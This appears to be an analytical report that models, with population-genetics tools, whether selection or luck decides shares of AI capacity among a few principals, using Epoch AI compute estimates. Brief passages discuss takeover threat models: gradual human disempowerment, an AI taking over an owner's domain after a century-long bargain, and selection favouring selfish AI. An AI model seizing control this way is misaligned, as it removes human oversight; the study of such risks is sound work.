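# Selection versus drift when a few long-lived principals control most AI capacity

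## What does it mean to ask whether selection or chance decides among a few AI owners?

Population geneticists explain the spread of a gene variant through two processes, selection and drift. Under selection, a variant becomes common over generations because its carriers leave more offspring. Drift is the accumulated effect of accidents unrelated to the variants, such as a flood that happens to kill the fastest rabbit on a hillside. Either process can take a variant from rarity to total dominance, and you can't tell from the end state alone which one was responsible. The distribution of power can be explained in the same two ways. When one firm, dynasty or state comes to dominate its rivals, it may have operated better, or it may have had a good start and a run of luck.

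Suppose that a handful of firms, states and very rich individuals own most of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each owner is a principal, meaning a person, firm or state whose instructions a body of AI systems obeys. A principal's AI capacity is the computing power it can direct, together with the AI systems running on it. Its strategy is its lasting way of acting, such as how much it reinvests, how much risk it takes and how it treats rivals. Shares of capacity will shift over the years. If they shift because some strategies make capacity grow faster or survive longer, that is selection, and someone who knew which strategies do so could partly predict who will end up in control. If they shift mainly through luck, that knowledge would be of little use, and the starting shares would be a better guide.

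### Obedient AI and a few dozen people

Much of the current worry about competition and AI goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), whose argument does not assume that AI systems are obedient. The paper describes how humanity could lose its influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. In its account, these social systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems have always needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI that does all of this work better would remove that need, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits might come to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens.

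Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that lets AI decide, and a state that relies on humans for defence or administration falls behind its rivals. Those that hold out eventually lose their place to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the whole can move away from human interests even while every system correctly pursues its own local goal. They call this movement drift and cite the economist Robin Hanson, who warns of "cultural drift" in a similar sense. They mean a change in the aims of people or institutions. From here on, this report uses "drift" only in the geneticist's sense of a change in shares through luck.

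How much of the argument still holds if every AI system has intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants? Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on AI and the concentration of power, considers this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose out. Wages would disappear, income would flow to the owners of capital, and aligned AI would invest it for them, so economic power would concentrate in few human hands. But he doubts that the people at the top would lose control too. He estimates that dozens of people control the few dominant countries and leading AI companies, and they would have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them of an approaching catastrophe. He therefore asks how strong the selection pressure to "compete viciously" would be on such a group, compared with their selfish reasons for keeping control.

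He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, partly because he thinks such a small number of owners could coordinate. The figure comes from notes he describes as very rough, written after a couple of days' work, and isn't based on a model. The question is still worth asking, even if humans stay firmly in charge, because ruthless owners and restrained ones would use the same capacity differently.

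In a reply, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author disputes that dozens of people control states and large companies. He argues that the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the organisation, and that AI systems may obey the organisation too. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king long ago lost any say over it. (Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose their powers quietly, since one was executed and another deposed.) The definition of a principal can accommodate the co-author's point. If a ministry's AI systems obey the ministry, then the ministry is the principal, and its strategy depends more on its rules and incentives than on anyone's temperament. Even if the principals are organisations, there may still be only a few of them.

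The other author describes how competition could do damage even with obedient AI. An owner might accept a bargain that gives them a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Once enough owners accept such bargains, the rest have to match them, because an owner who loses power in the short term can't carry out long-term plans. Davidson answered that this brings misalignment back in, since an owner could just as well hand over to an AI that represents the owner's interests. The other author disagreed and said that the trade-off may just be a fact about the world. The dispute is hard to settle in the abstract, but the mechanism works only if owners who take the bargain gain on the others by enough, and for long enough, that patient owners can't keep their power without taking it as well. So it too depends on the strength of selection,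 which neither side has measured.

Kulveit and colleagues cite among their forerunners an openly Darwinian argument by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, would probably favour selfish AI systems, and might eventually drive humans to extinction. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds multiply faster than others. Selection occurs wherever all three hold. They would presumably hold among AI owners too, since owners differ in strategy, tend to stick to their strategies and grow at different rates.

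But the three conditions establish only that some selection occurs, not that it outweighs luck, and they hold for five owners as they do for five million. Hendrycks treats how strong selection is as the open question, and he expects it to be strong where many varied systems compete and adapt quickly. His population consists of AI systems, which might go through several generations in a few minutes. If every system carries out its owner's wishes, however, the population that matters for control over capacity is the owners. Selection among AI systems then affects which software an owner runs, but control moves only when one owner gains on another, and owners are few and may last for decades.

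### How geneticists measure the strength of selection

The strength of selection on a variant is its fitness difference, written *s*. If carriers leave on average 10% more offspring than non-carriers, *s* is 0.1. This advantage compounds each generation, so how fast the variant spreads in years depends on the generation time, the typical interval between a parent's birth and its offspring's. With *s* at 0.1, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles in about seven generations, which takes a few hours in bacteria and nearly two centuries in humans.

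Drift moves the same ratio up and down regardless of merit. One accidental death removes a fifth of a population of five but only a tenth of a percent of a population of a thousand, where accidents in opposite directions largely cancel. They never cancel entirely, so without new variants the ratio keeps changing until one variant has displaced all others, which geneticists call fixation. A variant that does not affect survival or reproduction reaches fixation with a probability equal to its starting share.

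Headcount can be a poor guide to how much drift to expect, so geneticists use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. A herd of 1,000 animals with 990 breeding females and only 10 breeding males drifts as fast as an ideal population of about 40. Every calf gets half its genes from one of those ten males, so chance events that affect them have a large effect on the herd's genes.

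A small founding group also limits what selection can act on, through the founder effect. If ten birds colonise an island, selection has only the variants among those ten to work on, even if a more useful one exists on the mainland. Selection among a handful of early AI owners would likewise be limited to the strategies they happened to bring.

Biologists argued for much of the twentieth century over how much drift matters. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, thought it played at most a minor part in evolution, and his view prevailed for decades. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most evolutionary change at the molecular level spreads by drift, because it makes no difference to the organism. His colleague Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in the 1970s to variants that make a small difference. Under the resulting nearly neutral theory, selection governs a variant's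 fate only when the effective population size multiplied by *s* is well above 1. If the product is well below 1, the variant behaves almost as if it had no effect, and in between, both selection and drift matter.

Comparing how long selection and drift take shows why the rule is plausible. Selection needs roughly 1/*s* generations to change the ratio of carriers to non-carriers substantially. Starting from an even mix, drift needs a number of generations comparable to the effective population size to carry one variant to fixation. The faster process tends to decide the outcome. Versions of the rule differ by a factor of two or four depending on the model, so it gives an approximate range rather than a sharp threshold. Its main lesson is that the strength of an advantage depends on population size as well as on the advantage itself, so the same 10% can be decisive in a large population and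 nearly irrelevant in a small one.

### Five individuals and a thousand

In 1958 the statistician Patrick Moran published a model simple enough to work through by hand. The population has a fixed size, *N*. In each step, one individual reproduces and one dies, and a copy of the parent replaces the one that died. Fitter individuals are somewhat more likely to reproduce. The individual that dies is chosen at random and may be the one that just reproduced. *N* steps make up one generation.

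Suppose one of five individuals carries a 10% advantage. The carrier has a weight of 1.1 in the draw for reproduction and the others have a weight of 1 each, so the carrier reproduces with probability 1.1/5.1, or 21.6%, compared with 20% without the advantage. The number of carriers rises to two if the carrier reproduces and one of the others dies, which has a probability of 21.6% × 80%, or 17.3%. It falls to zero if one of the others reproduces and the carrier dies, which has a probability of 78.4% × 20%, or 15.7%. The number stays the same in the remaining 67% of steps.

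The number of carriers is therefore 1.1 times as likely to rise as to fall at each change, however many carriers there are. It follows a random walk in which 52.4% of changes are rises and 47.6% are falls. When there is only one carrier, the first change leaves none almost half the time, even with the advantage.

The probability of fixation follows from the tilt. Write *r* for the relative fitness, 1 + *s*, and ρ for the chance that a single carrier's descendants take over. Going from no carriers to one adds ρ to the chance of fixation. Because rises are *r* times as likely as falls, going from one carrier to two adds only ρ/*r*, going from two to three adds ρ/*r*², and so on. With *N* carriers fixation is complete, so all these additions must sum to 1:

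ρ = 1 / (1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + … + 1/*r*^(*N*−1))

Without an advantage, every term in the sum is 1, and a single carrier among five takes over with probability 1/5, or 20%. With a 10% advantage, the five terms add up to 4.17, and the probability rises to 24%. With the same advantage in a population of 1,000, the sum is almost exactly 11 and the probability is 9.1%, compared with 0.1% by chance alone.

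So the same advantage multiplies the carrier's chances by 1.2 in the small population and by about 91 in the large one. If we use headcount as the effective population size, the product in the nearly neutral rule is 0.5 for the population of five and 100 for the population of a thousand, which puts them on opposite sides of the rule's threshold.

It may look odd that the carrier does better in absolute terms among five, with 24% against 9.1%. The reason is that one individual in five already holds a fifth of the population. A fairer comparison gives the variant the same share in both cases, with 200 carriers among the thousand. Moran's model then yields the following chances of fixation:

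| Fitness of carriers relative to others | 1 carrier among 5 | 1 carrier among 1,000 | 200 carriers among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 16% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Equal | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10% higher | 24% | 9.1% | practically 100% |
| Twice as high | 52% | 50% | practically 100% |

A variant that starts with a 20% share and has a 10% advantage is almost certain to win in a population of a thousand, but in a population of five the advantage hardly improves its odds. Competition also weeds out bad strategies less reliably in the small population. As the top row shows, a variant with a 10% handicap has no realistic chance of winning among a thousand but wins about one time in six among five.

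In a population this small, the starting number of carriers matters more than a 10% advantage. Adding a second carrier at the outset, with no advantage, would raise the chance of fixation from 20% to 40%, whereas giving a single carrier the 10% advantage raises it by four percentage points. Selection also has little time to act. A single carrier without an advantage takes over or disappears after about ten steps on average, or two generations, while a 10% advantage takes seven generations to double the ratio of carriers to others.

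Selection can still affect the outcome in a small population. A variant that reproduces twice as fast as its rivals takes over more than half the time, even if it starts with one carrier among five. Whether selection would be weak among a few AI owners therefore depends on how large the lasting differences between their strategies would be, as well as on the number of owners.

It also needs a reason to think owners resemble Moran's individuals, and in several respects they clearly do not. His individuals are all the same size, the population never grows, and one variant can gain only when a carrier of another dies. AI owners hold very unequal amounts of capacity, the total may expand quickly, and one owner can double its share while every rival survives. The rule can apply to them only if *s*, population size and generation have meaningful counterparts for shares of AI capacity.

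## How does the biological model carry over to shares of AI capacity?

A principal uses its computing power to earn income or win a larger budget, spends part of the proceeds on more computing power, and retires old equipment. These gains and losses multiply its capacity by some factor each year. This factor takes the place of the number of offspring in the biological model, and a strategy has an advantage if it tends to make the factor larger.

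Suppose principal A's capacity grows by 50% in a year and principal B's by 25%. The ratio of A's capacity to B's then rises by a factor of 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. Growth common to both cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend on whether the world's total capacity stays constant or doubles. The two can also start at very different sizes, and one can gain on the other without anyone dying. The ratio therefore avoids the features of Moran's model that fit AI owners worst.

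Because the yearly factors multiply, it is easier to follow the logarithm of the ratio, to which each year simply adds a number. The year in the example adds ln 1.2, or about 0.18. Some of this comes from lasting differences in strategy and the rest from luck. Write δ for the lasting part, which is the growth advantage, and σ for the standard deviation of the yearly luck, which is the relative volatility. If both stay constant, and luck in one year is independent of luck in the next, then after *T* years

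ln(A/B) = ln(A₀/B₀) + δ*T* + luck,

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting amounts and the luck has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ√*T*. The square root appears because the variances of independent years add up to σ²*T*, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

The model has precedents in both biology and economics. Meyer and Shnerb (2018), in *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment*, describe two competing species whose relative fitness changes with the environment. The logarithm of the ratio of their populations follows the same kind of random walk, biased by the average advantage. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017) relate the growth of investors' relative wealth to population genetics.

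### When a lasting advantage overtakes luck

The advantage grows in proportion to time and the luck only in proportion to its square root, so the advantage must eventually become the larger of the two. They are equal when δ*T* = σ√*T*, which gives

*T* = (σ/δ)².

A relative volatility of 30% means that luck in a typical year multiplies or divides the ratio of two principals' shares by up to about 1.35. With that volatility and a growth advantage of 2% a year, the crossover from drift to selection comes after (0.30/0.02)², or 225, years. With a volatility of 40% and an advantage of 20%, it comes after only 4 years. These values are illustrative and do not come from data on AI developers.

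The crossover is gradual. If two principals start level, the one with the better strategy has an 84% chance of being ahead at the crossover point. This is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls no more than one standard deviation below its mean. The table gives that principal's chance of being ahead at other times.

| Years since an equal start | Better strategy ahead (δ 2%, σ 30%) | Better strategy ahead (δ 20%, σ 40%) |
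|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 69% |
| 4 | 55% | 84% |
| 10 | 58% | 94% |
| 25 | 63% | 99% |
| 100 | 75% | practically 100% |
| 225 | 84% | practically 100% |

In the slow case, someone who knew which strategy was better could predict the leader after a decade only slightly more accurately than by tossing a coin. The crossover time is proportional to the square of σ/δ, so halving the advantage δ quadruples it.

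It is easy to overlook how long selection takes in theories of competition that consider only the very long run. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study investors who use different methods to learn how to bet on random events. They measure an investor's regret, which is the shortfall in logarithmic growth relative to the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. They prove that an investor survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. Even an investor whose regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of time does not survive against a rival who updates correctly and has the true model among a finite set of candidates. The slower learner's share of wealth shrinks towards zero, even though its yearly disadvantage also shrinks.

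In that result, luck does not affect the eventual outcome, but the market runs forever. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) estimates how long selection takes. If everyone has the same preferences, investors with wrong beliefs about the economy's growth also lose out eventually, but the model's calibrations show an "excessively slow" process. Slight differences in preferences can even let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate. Similarly, proving that an AI owner's strategy must win in the long run would tell us little about who is in control after thirty years.

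The estimated crossover is probably too early because it assumes that luck starts afresh each year, while a lucky contract or a hostile court ruling can affect an owner for several years. Danino and Shnerb (2017), in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*, model this for species by giving environmental luck both a size and a typical duration. The strength of the noise in their model is proportional to the duration times the square of the size. If lucky and unlucky spells of the same size last twice as long, the variance they build up over the long run doubles, and so does the crossover time, from 225 years to 450.

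### How often the better strategy wins

Under the log-ratio model, neither principal's capacity ever reaches zero, so the model needs a threshold at which the leader counts as having won. Biologists sometimes use such thresholds too. In simulations of evolving populations, *From Bad to Good* counts a mutation as fixed once at least 95% of the surviving genotypes carry it. Here the threshold is a ratio of 99 to 1, at which the loser has 1% of the two principals' combined capacity. On the log scale, this is a distance of *b* = ln 99, or about 4.6, from an equal start in either direction.

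The chance that the better strategy reaches its limit first follows from a quantity that stays constant on average. Write *X* for the logarithm of the ratio and *k* for 2δ/σ². The advantage pushes *X* upwards and so pushes e^(−*kX*) down. Luck pushes the average of e^(−*kX*) up, because an exponential gains more from a fall in *X* than it loses from an equal rise. With this value of *k* the two effects cancel exactly. At an equal start *X* is zero and the quantity equals 1, so its average at the end must also be 1. If *P* is the probability that the better strategy wins,

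*P* e^(−*kb*) + (1 − *P*) e^(*kb*) = 1.

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = (1 − e^(−*kb*)) / (1 − e^(−2*kb*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2δ*b*/σ²)).

With δ at 2% and σ at 30%, the exponent 2δ*b*/σ² is about 2.04, and the better strategy wins with a probability of about 88.5%. The final logarithm is +4.6 in 88.5% of cases and −4.6 in the rest, which averages 3.54. Since the logarithm rises by an average of 0.02 a year, the contest lasts 3.54/0.02, or 177 years, on average. If neither strategy had an advantage, it would last about 235 years on average and be decided by luck alone.

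The result depends on where the limit lies:

| Ratio at which one side is finished | δ 2%, σ 30%: better strategy wins | Expected years | δ 20%, σ 40%: better strategy wins | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 58% | 5 | 85% | 2 |
| 9 to 1 | 73% | 50 | 99.6% | 11 |
| 99 to 1 | 88.5% | 177 | practically 100% | 23 |
| 999 to 1 | 96% | 315 | practically 100% | 35 |

If a two-to-one lead were enough to shut out a rival permanently, a 2% advantage would hardly matter, because luck would usually settle the contest within a few years, long before the advantage had time to build up. Requiring a larger lead gives selection more time, so the 88.5% figure depends on the lead required, not just on the 2% advantage. A quick win is also no evidence of a better strategy, because for given values of δ and σ and an equal start, the weaker strategy's wins take exactly as long on average as the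 better strategy's.

The formula closely resembles the one geneticists use. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the probability of fixation for a variant with any starting share. For organisms with one copy of each gene, a starting share *p* and an effective population size *N*, it is

(1 − e^(−2*Nsp*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

*Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses this version with a starting share of one half. Kimura's formula then reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−*Ns*)), which has the same form as the result for two principals. *Ns* corresponds to 2δ*b*/σ², so if the yearly advantage δ corresponds to *s*, then 2*b*/σ² corresponds to the population size *N*.

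For the slow case, this substitute population size is about 102, and multiplying it by 2% gives 2.04. Under the nearly neutral rule, selection and luck both matter at that value. The fast case gives 11.5, well inside the range where selection governs. The choice of generation length doesn't affect these results, because counting in months instead of years divides both δ and σ² by twelve and leaves their ratio unchanged.

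If two principals with identical strategies hold 80% and 20% of the capacity, the smaller one starts ln 4, or 1.39, below the midpoint and has a 35% chance of reaching 99% first, compared with a 20% chance of winning in Moran's model. If it also has the 2% advantage of the slow case, its chance rises to 77%. Small holders do better than under genetic drift because luck multiplies holdings, so a small holder can grow by repeated doubling. Danino and Shnerb find the same effect in species. When luck affects a whole type at once, a single mutant with no average advantage can take over in far fewer steps than under ordinary drift. With a population of 100,000 and an illustrative noise strength of 0.1, their approximation gives it a chance of about 0.5%, compared with 0.001% under ordinary drift.

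### Luck that strikes all of an owner's capacity at once

These formulas include neither the number of principals nor the number of chips they own, whereas in genetics population size determines the strength of drift. They differ because the randomness comes from different sources.

The accidents behind genetic drift are independent. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* compares them to coin flips that decide whether each individual survives, grows or reproduces. If the number of offspring varied randomly and independently by 30% for each of 10,000 animals, the total would vary by only 0.3%. A drought, however, can affect all 10,000 at once. Fluctuations in the total grow in proportion to the population when accidents are shared, but only with its square root when they are independent.

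An AI owner's capacity is exposed to both independent and shared luck. Chips fail independently, and among a million chips these failures average out almost perfectly. But a failed research programme, an export ban or a bad decision by the chief executive affects the entire stock, however large it is. A principal with a hundred times as much capacity might have more varied lines of business and so somewhat steadier growth, but it does not have a hundred times as many independent chances. This is the most important way in which the comparison with genetic drift fails. A model that treated every chip or AI system as a member of the population would therefore badly underestimate the effect of luck.

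The analogy breaks down with textbook drift more than with biology as a whole. In nearly all the systems that Danino and Shnerb reviewed, population sizes fluctuate much more than independent accidents would produce. Kimura had already considered a selective advantage that varies at random, in a population so large that ordinary drift hardly matters. He found that a variant that is beneficial on average can still be lost if its mean advantage is less than half the variance of the advantage. In his example, a variant that starts with a 1% share and has a mean advantage of a tenth of the variance has about a 3% chance of fixation.

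Tomoko Ohta's *Fixation probability of a mutant influenced by random fluctuation of selection intensity* (1972) examines how the two kinds of luck combine. Ohta showed that the outcome depends on the ratio of the average advantage to its variance, as well as on the product of population size and average advantage. When twice the average is half as large as the variance, a variant with a value of 1,000 on her scale of population size times advantage behaves as if the value were about 10. The slow case for AI owners has nearly the same ratio, since 2δ/σ² is 0.44. But Ohta found that the fluctuations made little difference when they came from accidents specific to individual carriers, and so shrank as carriers became more numerous.

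Under shared luck, a larger population improves the better species' chances, but only very slowly. In Meyer and Shnerb's model of pairwise competition, population size affects the outcome through its logarithm. Suppose two species start with equal numbers, with the advantage and volatility of the slow case and one generation per year. Meyer and Shnerb's approximation then gives the better species an 84% chance of winning in a population of a thousand and about 99% in a population of a million. With independent accidents alone, it would be practically certain to win even in the population of a thousand. The logarithm corresponds to *b*. It measures how far one species can fall behind before so few members are left that individual accidents decide its fate.

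### Several owners with the same strategy

The number of principals matters once several of them follow the same strategy. If a court ruling severely harms one cautious owner, another may have an excellent year, and the total capacity under cautious management changes less than either owner's capacity does. Strategies then behave somewhat like gene variants, and owners like the organisms that carry them.

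Suppose each of two strategies has five equally large holders whose luck is independent. Luck then adds only a fifth as much variance to the difference between the two totals as it would with one holder each, so in the slow case the crossover comes after 45 years instead of 225. If one strategy has five holders and the other has one, the crossover comes after 135 years, because the single holder's luck varies as much as before.

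Holders of the same strategy will rarely have fully independent luck. Because they think alike, they may buy from the same supplier or bet on the same technology. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank, 2011) describes the corresponding problem for carriers of a gene variant. If σ² is the variance of each carrier's success and ρ is the correlation between carriers, the variance of the variant's average success is ρσ² in a large population. The average then varies as much as the average of 1/ρ independent carriers, no matter how large the population is.

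If luck had an illustrative correlation of 0.25 among holders of the same strategy and none between strategies, five holders on each side would bring the crossover down to 90 years. Adding more holders could never bring it below 56 years, because each side's holders would count for at most four independent ones. Luck common to both strategies would be harmless, since a worldwide chip shortage that slows every owner equally leaves the ratio between the strategies unchanged. Luck stays strong when it is correlated among holders of one strategy but not shared with holders of the other.

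Averaging luck across holders also becomes less effective as their shares diverge. After 45 years in the slow case, a one-standard-deviation difference in luck leaves one owner with more than seven times the capacity of another that follows the same strategy. By then one of the five may hold most of the capacity that follows the strategy, so the strategy's growth depends mostly on that owner's luck. The 45-year estimate is therefore optimistic. Even where five holders are enough for the better strategy to prevail, its advantage doesn't affect which of them ends up with the most capacity, and that can still be left to chance.

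### Where the comparison breaks down

A gene variant spreads because parents pass on copies of it, but when an AI owner grows, the same firm or state gets larger without copying itself. Its strategy therefore lasts only as long as the owner keeps following it. If a new chief executive abandons the strategy after ten years, the firm keeps its capacity but loses its growth advantage. In the slow case, ten years of advantage add 0.2 to the logarithm of the ratio, while random changes over the same period have a standard deviation of 0.95. A series of such short advantages in different directions would have almost no visible effect.

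Imitation can end an advantage just as quickly. A rival who copies a successful strategy spreads it without giving up any capacity. Fudenberg and Harris, and later Hofbauer and Imhof, studied a game-theory model closely related to the growth model, in which a random shock strikes each type's growth as a whole. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, show that random shocks produce different dynamics when players copy successful strategies instead. Strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone does worse, remain stable under imitation however large the shocks are. Copies are also often inexact. Akçay and Hirshleifer (2021), in *Social finance as cultural evolution, transmission bias, and market dynamics*, point out that investors' beliefs and strategies change as they pass from one person to another. A state that imitates a firm's way of investing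 in AI would presumably adapt it to its own purposes.

Moran's model has no counterpart to mergers, whose timing may depend partly on luck and partly on strategy. If three principals each hold a third of all capacity and two of them merge, the ratio between the merged owner and the remaining one jumps from 1 to 2. The logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.69, as much as a 2% annual advantage would add in about 35 years. The model also can't predict which of the two strategies the merged owner will follow, since that depends on who is in charge after the merger.

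Growth may also depend on size. The log-ratio model assumes that a strategy yields the same average growth whatever the owner's size. *Evolution in pecunia* (2021), which models investment strategies that compete for capital, drops a similar simplification and lets an asset's dividends rise with the wealth invested in it. Higher dividends can then attract more investment, which raises dividends further. That model still has a single evolutionarily stable strategy. But if larger AI owners grow faster simply because they are larger, early luck would reinforce itself, and fitting a constant δ would wrongly attribute the benefit of size to a better strategy.

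The opposite can happen when owners compete for a limited amount of capacity. Meyer and Shnerb compare pairwise fights with a forest in which trees die at random and seeds from the whole forest compete for each gap. In the forest, rapid changes in the environment help whichever species is rarer. If the average advantage of one species is small relative to the fluctuations, both species can survive for a long time. Something similar might happen if all owners regularly had to bid for the same scarce chips or electricity. However, capacity would have to become available regardless of its previous holder's strategy, and the owners' relative advantages would have to change quickly. Neither condition obviously holds for AI owners.

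Finally, owners choose their strategies deliberately, whereas mutations arise whether or not a species needs them. An owner who sees that it is losing might ally with others against the leader, or it might gamble. In the slow case with a limit of 99 to 1, the weaker strategy wins 11.5% of the time. If its owner could double the relative volatility to 60% without lowering its average logarithmic growth, its chance of winning would rise to 37.5%. This assumption is generous, because higher volatility usually lowers that growth. Still, volatility is no longer a fixed property of the environment when owners can influence it, and those with worse strategies have a reason to raise it while those with better ones have a reason to lower it.

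## How many independent principals are there?

The crossover time for two principals doesn't depend on how many others exist, but the number matters once several principals follow the same strategy, because their luck can then average out. A simple count would be misleading, because it would treat a principal with 1% of all capacity the same as one with 60%. Economists avoid this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which gives larger shares more weight.

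### The chance that two units of capacity have the same owner

Suppose you draw one unit of AI capacity at random, note its owner, put it back and draw again. An owner with a share *s* comes up both times with probability *s*². Adding these probabilities over all owners gives the index:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

Geneticists calculate the same sum for gene variants and call it homozygosity, the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene are the same variant. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) subtracts the sum from 1 to measure the diversity of practices that people learn from one another.

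If *n* owners hold equal shares, the index *H* is *n* × (1/*n*)², or 1/*n*. The effective number of principals is therefore 1/*H*, the number of equal owners that would give the same concentration. If two owners hold 80% and 20%, *H* is 0.68 and the effective number is about 1.5.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers all the computing power that five American developers use for research, training and serving customers. The figures are in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of simple operations per second.

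| Developer | Median, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

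The index is 0.222, which gives an effective number of about 4.5. Capacity is therefore spread nearly as evenly as if the five developers had equal shares, although OpenAI has almost three times as much as SpaceXAI.

The intervals are wide, but they don't change the effective number much. If DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the other four at the bottom of theirs, it would be 3.6. The most even combination the intervals allow gives 4.9. Both extremes require several estimates to be wrong in particular directions, so the true figure is probably closer to 4.5. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts SpaceXAI at 635,000 instead of 615,000, which makes almost no difference.

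Omitting Chinese developers matters more. Epoch AI (2026) says it started with American companies because it knows them better. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. The effective number of principals would rise to 5.4 if a single principal directed all of these chips, and to 6.0 if six firms each directed an equal share. These figures are too high insofar as some of the chips do other work, but they also leave out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

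How to count everyone else's capacity is a larger question. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. The five developers used about 38% of that. The rest ran advertising systems, image generators, smaller developers' models and other workloads. If the rest were divided among a very large number of tiny users, the index for the whole world would be 0.222 × 0.38², or about 0.03, and the effective number would be about 31. But a few large companies own much of it. Meta could move chips from its advertising systems to its AI laboratory without buying any, so a count based on current use understates how much capacity Meta could direct.

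### Who can give the final order?

Counting by chip owner gives a similar number of principals but a different list. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, Epoch's figures for the others are just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. The effective number among these five is 4.1. For all AI chips it is between 7 and 8, if no other owner has more than Oracle.

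Only Google and Meta appear on both lists. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity, so they barely appear in the count by owner. While a lease runs, the tenant decides what the chips do, which makes the tenant the principal. But the landlord can affect how fast the tenant grows. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic is responding by leasing computing capacity in data centres where other partners provide the buildings and power.

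A lease can also suddenly change the ratio of two principals' capacities. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Applied to the December medians, that transfer would raise the ratio of Anthropic's capacity to SpaceXAI's from 1.9 to 4.4, but would lower the effective number only from 4.5 to 4.3. SpaceX gave up the capacity voluntarily in exchange for rent, so a shift like this need not mean that one strategy has beaten another.

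Customers give AI systems instructions too. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve around a billion people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026. But customers can only ask for what the developer permits, and the developer can withdraw the service, so the developer still has final authority.

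It is harder to say who gives that order inside the developer. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has an unusually elaborate arrangement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that its seven co-founders decide by majority how to cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so four people could decide such a vote. But a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, although it can replace the board majority. In a serious dispute the trust would probably prevail, but only after changing the board.

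Control is simpler at the other developers. The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a majority at Google's parent company, and a non-profit foundation appointed the board of OpenAI's business. If we replace each developer with the people or body in control of it, the effective number remains 4.5, because none of them controls more than one of the five. The substitution does change whose aims the capacity serves, and how easily a death or a quarrel could change those aims.

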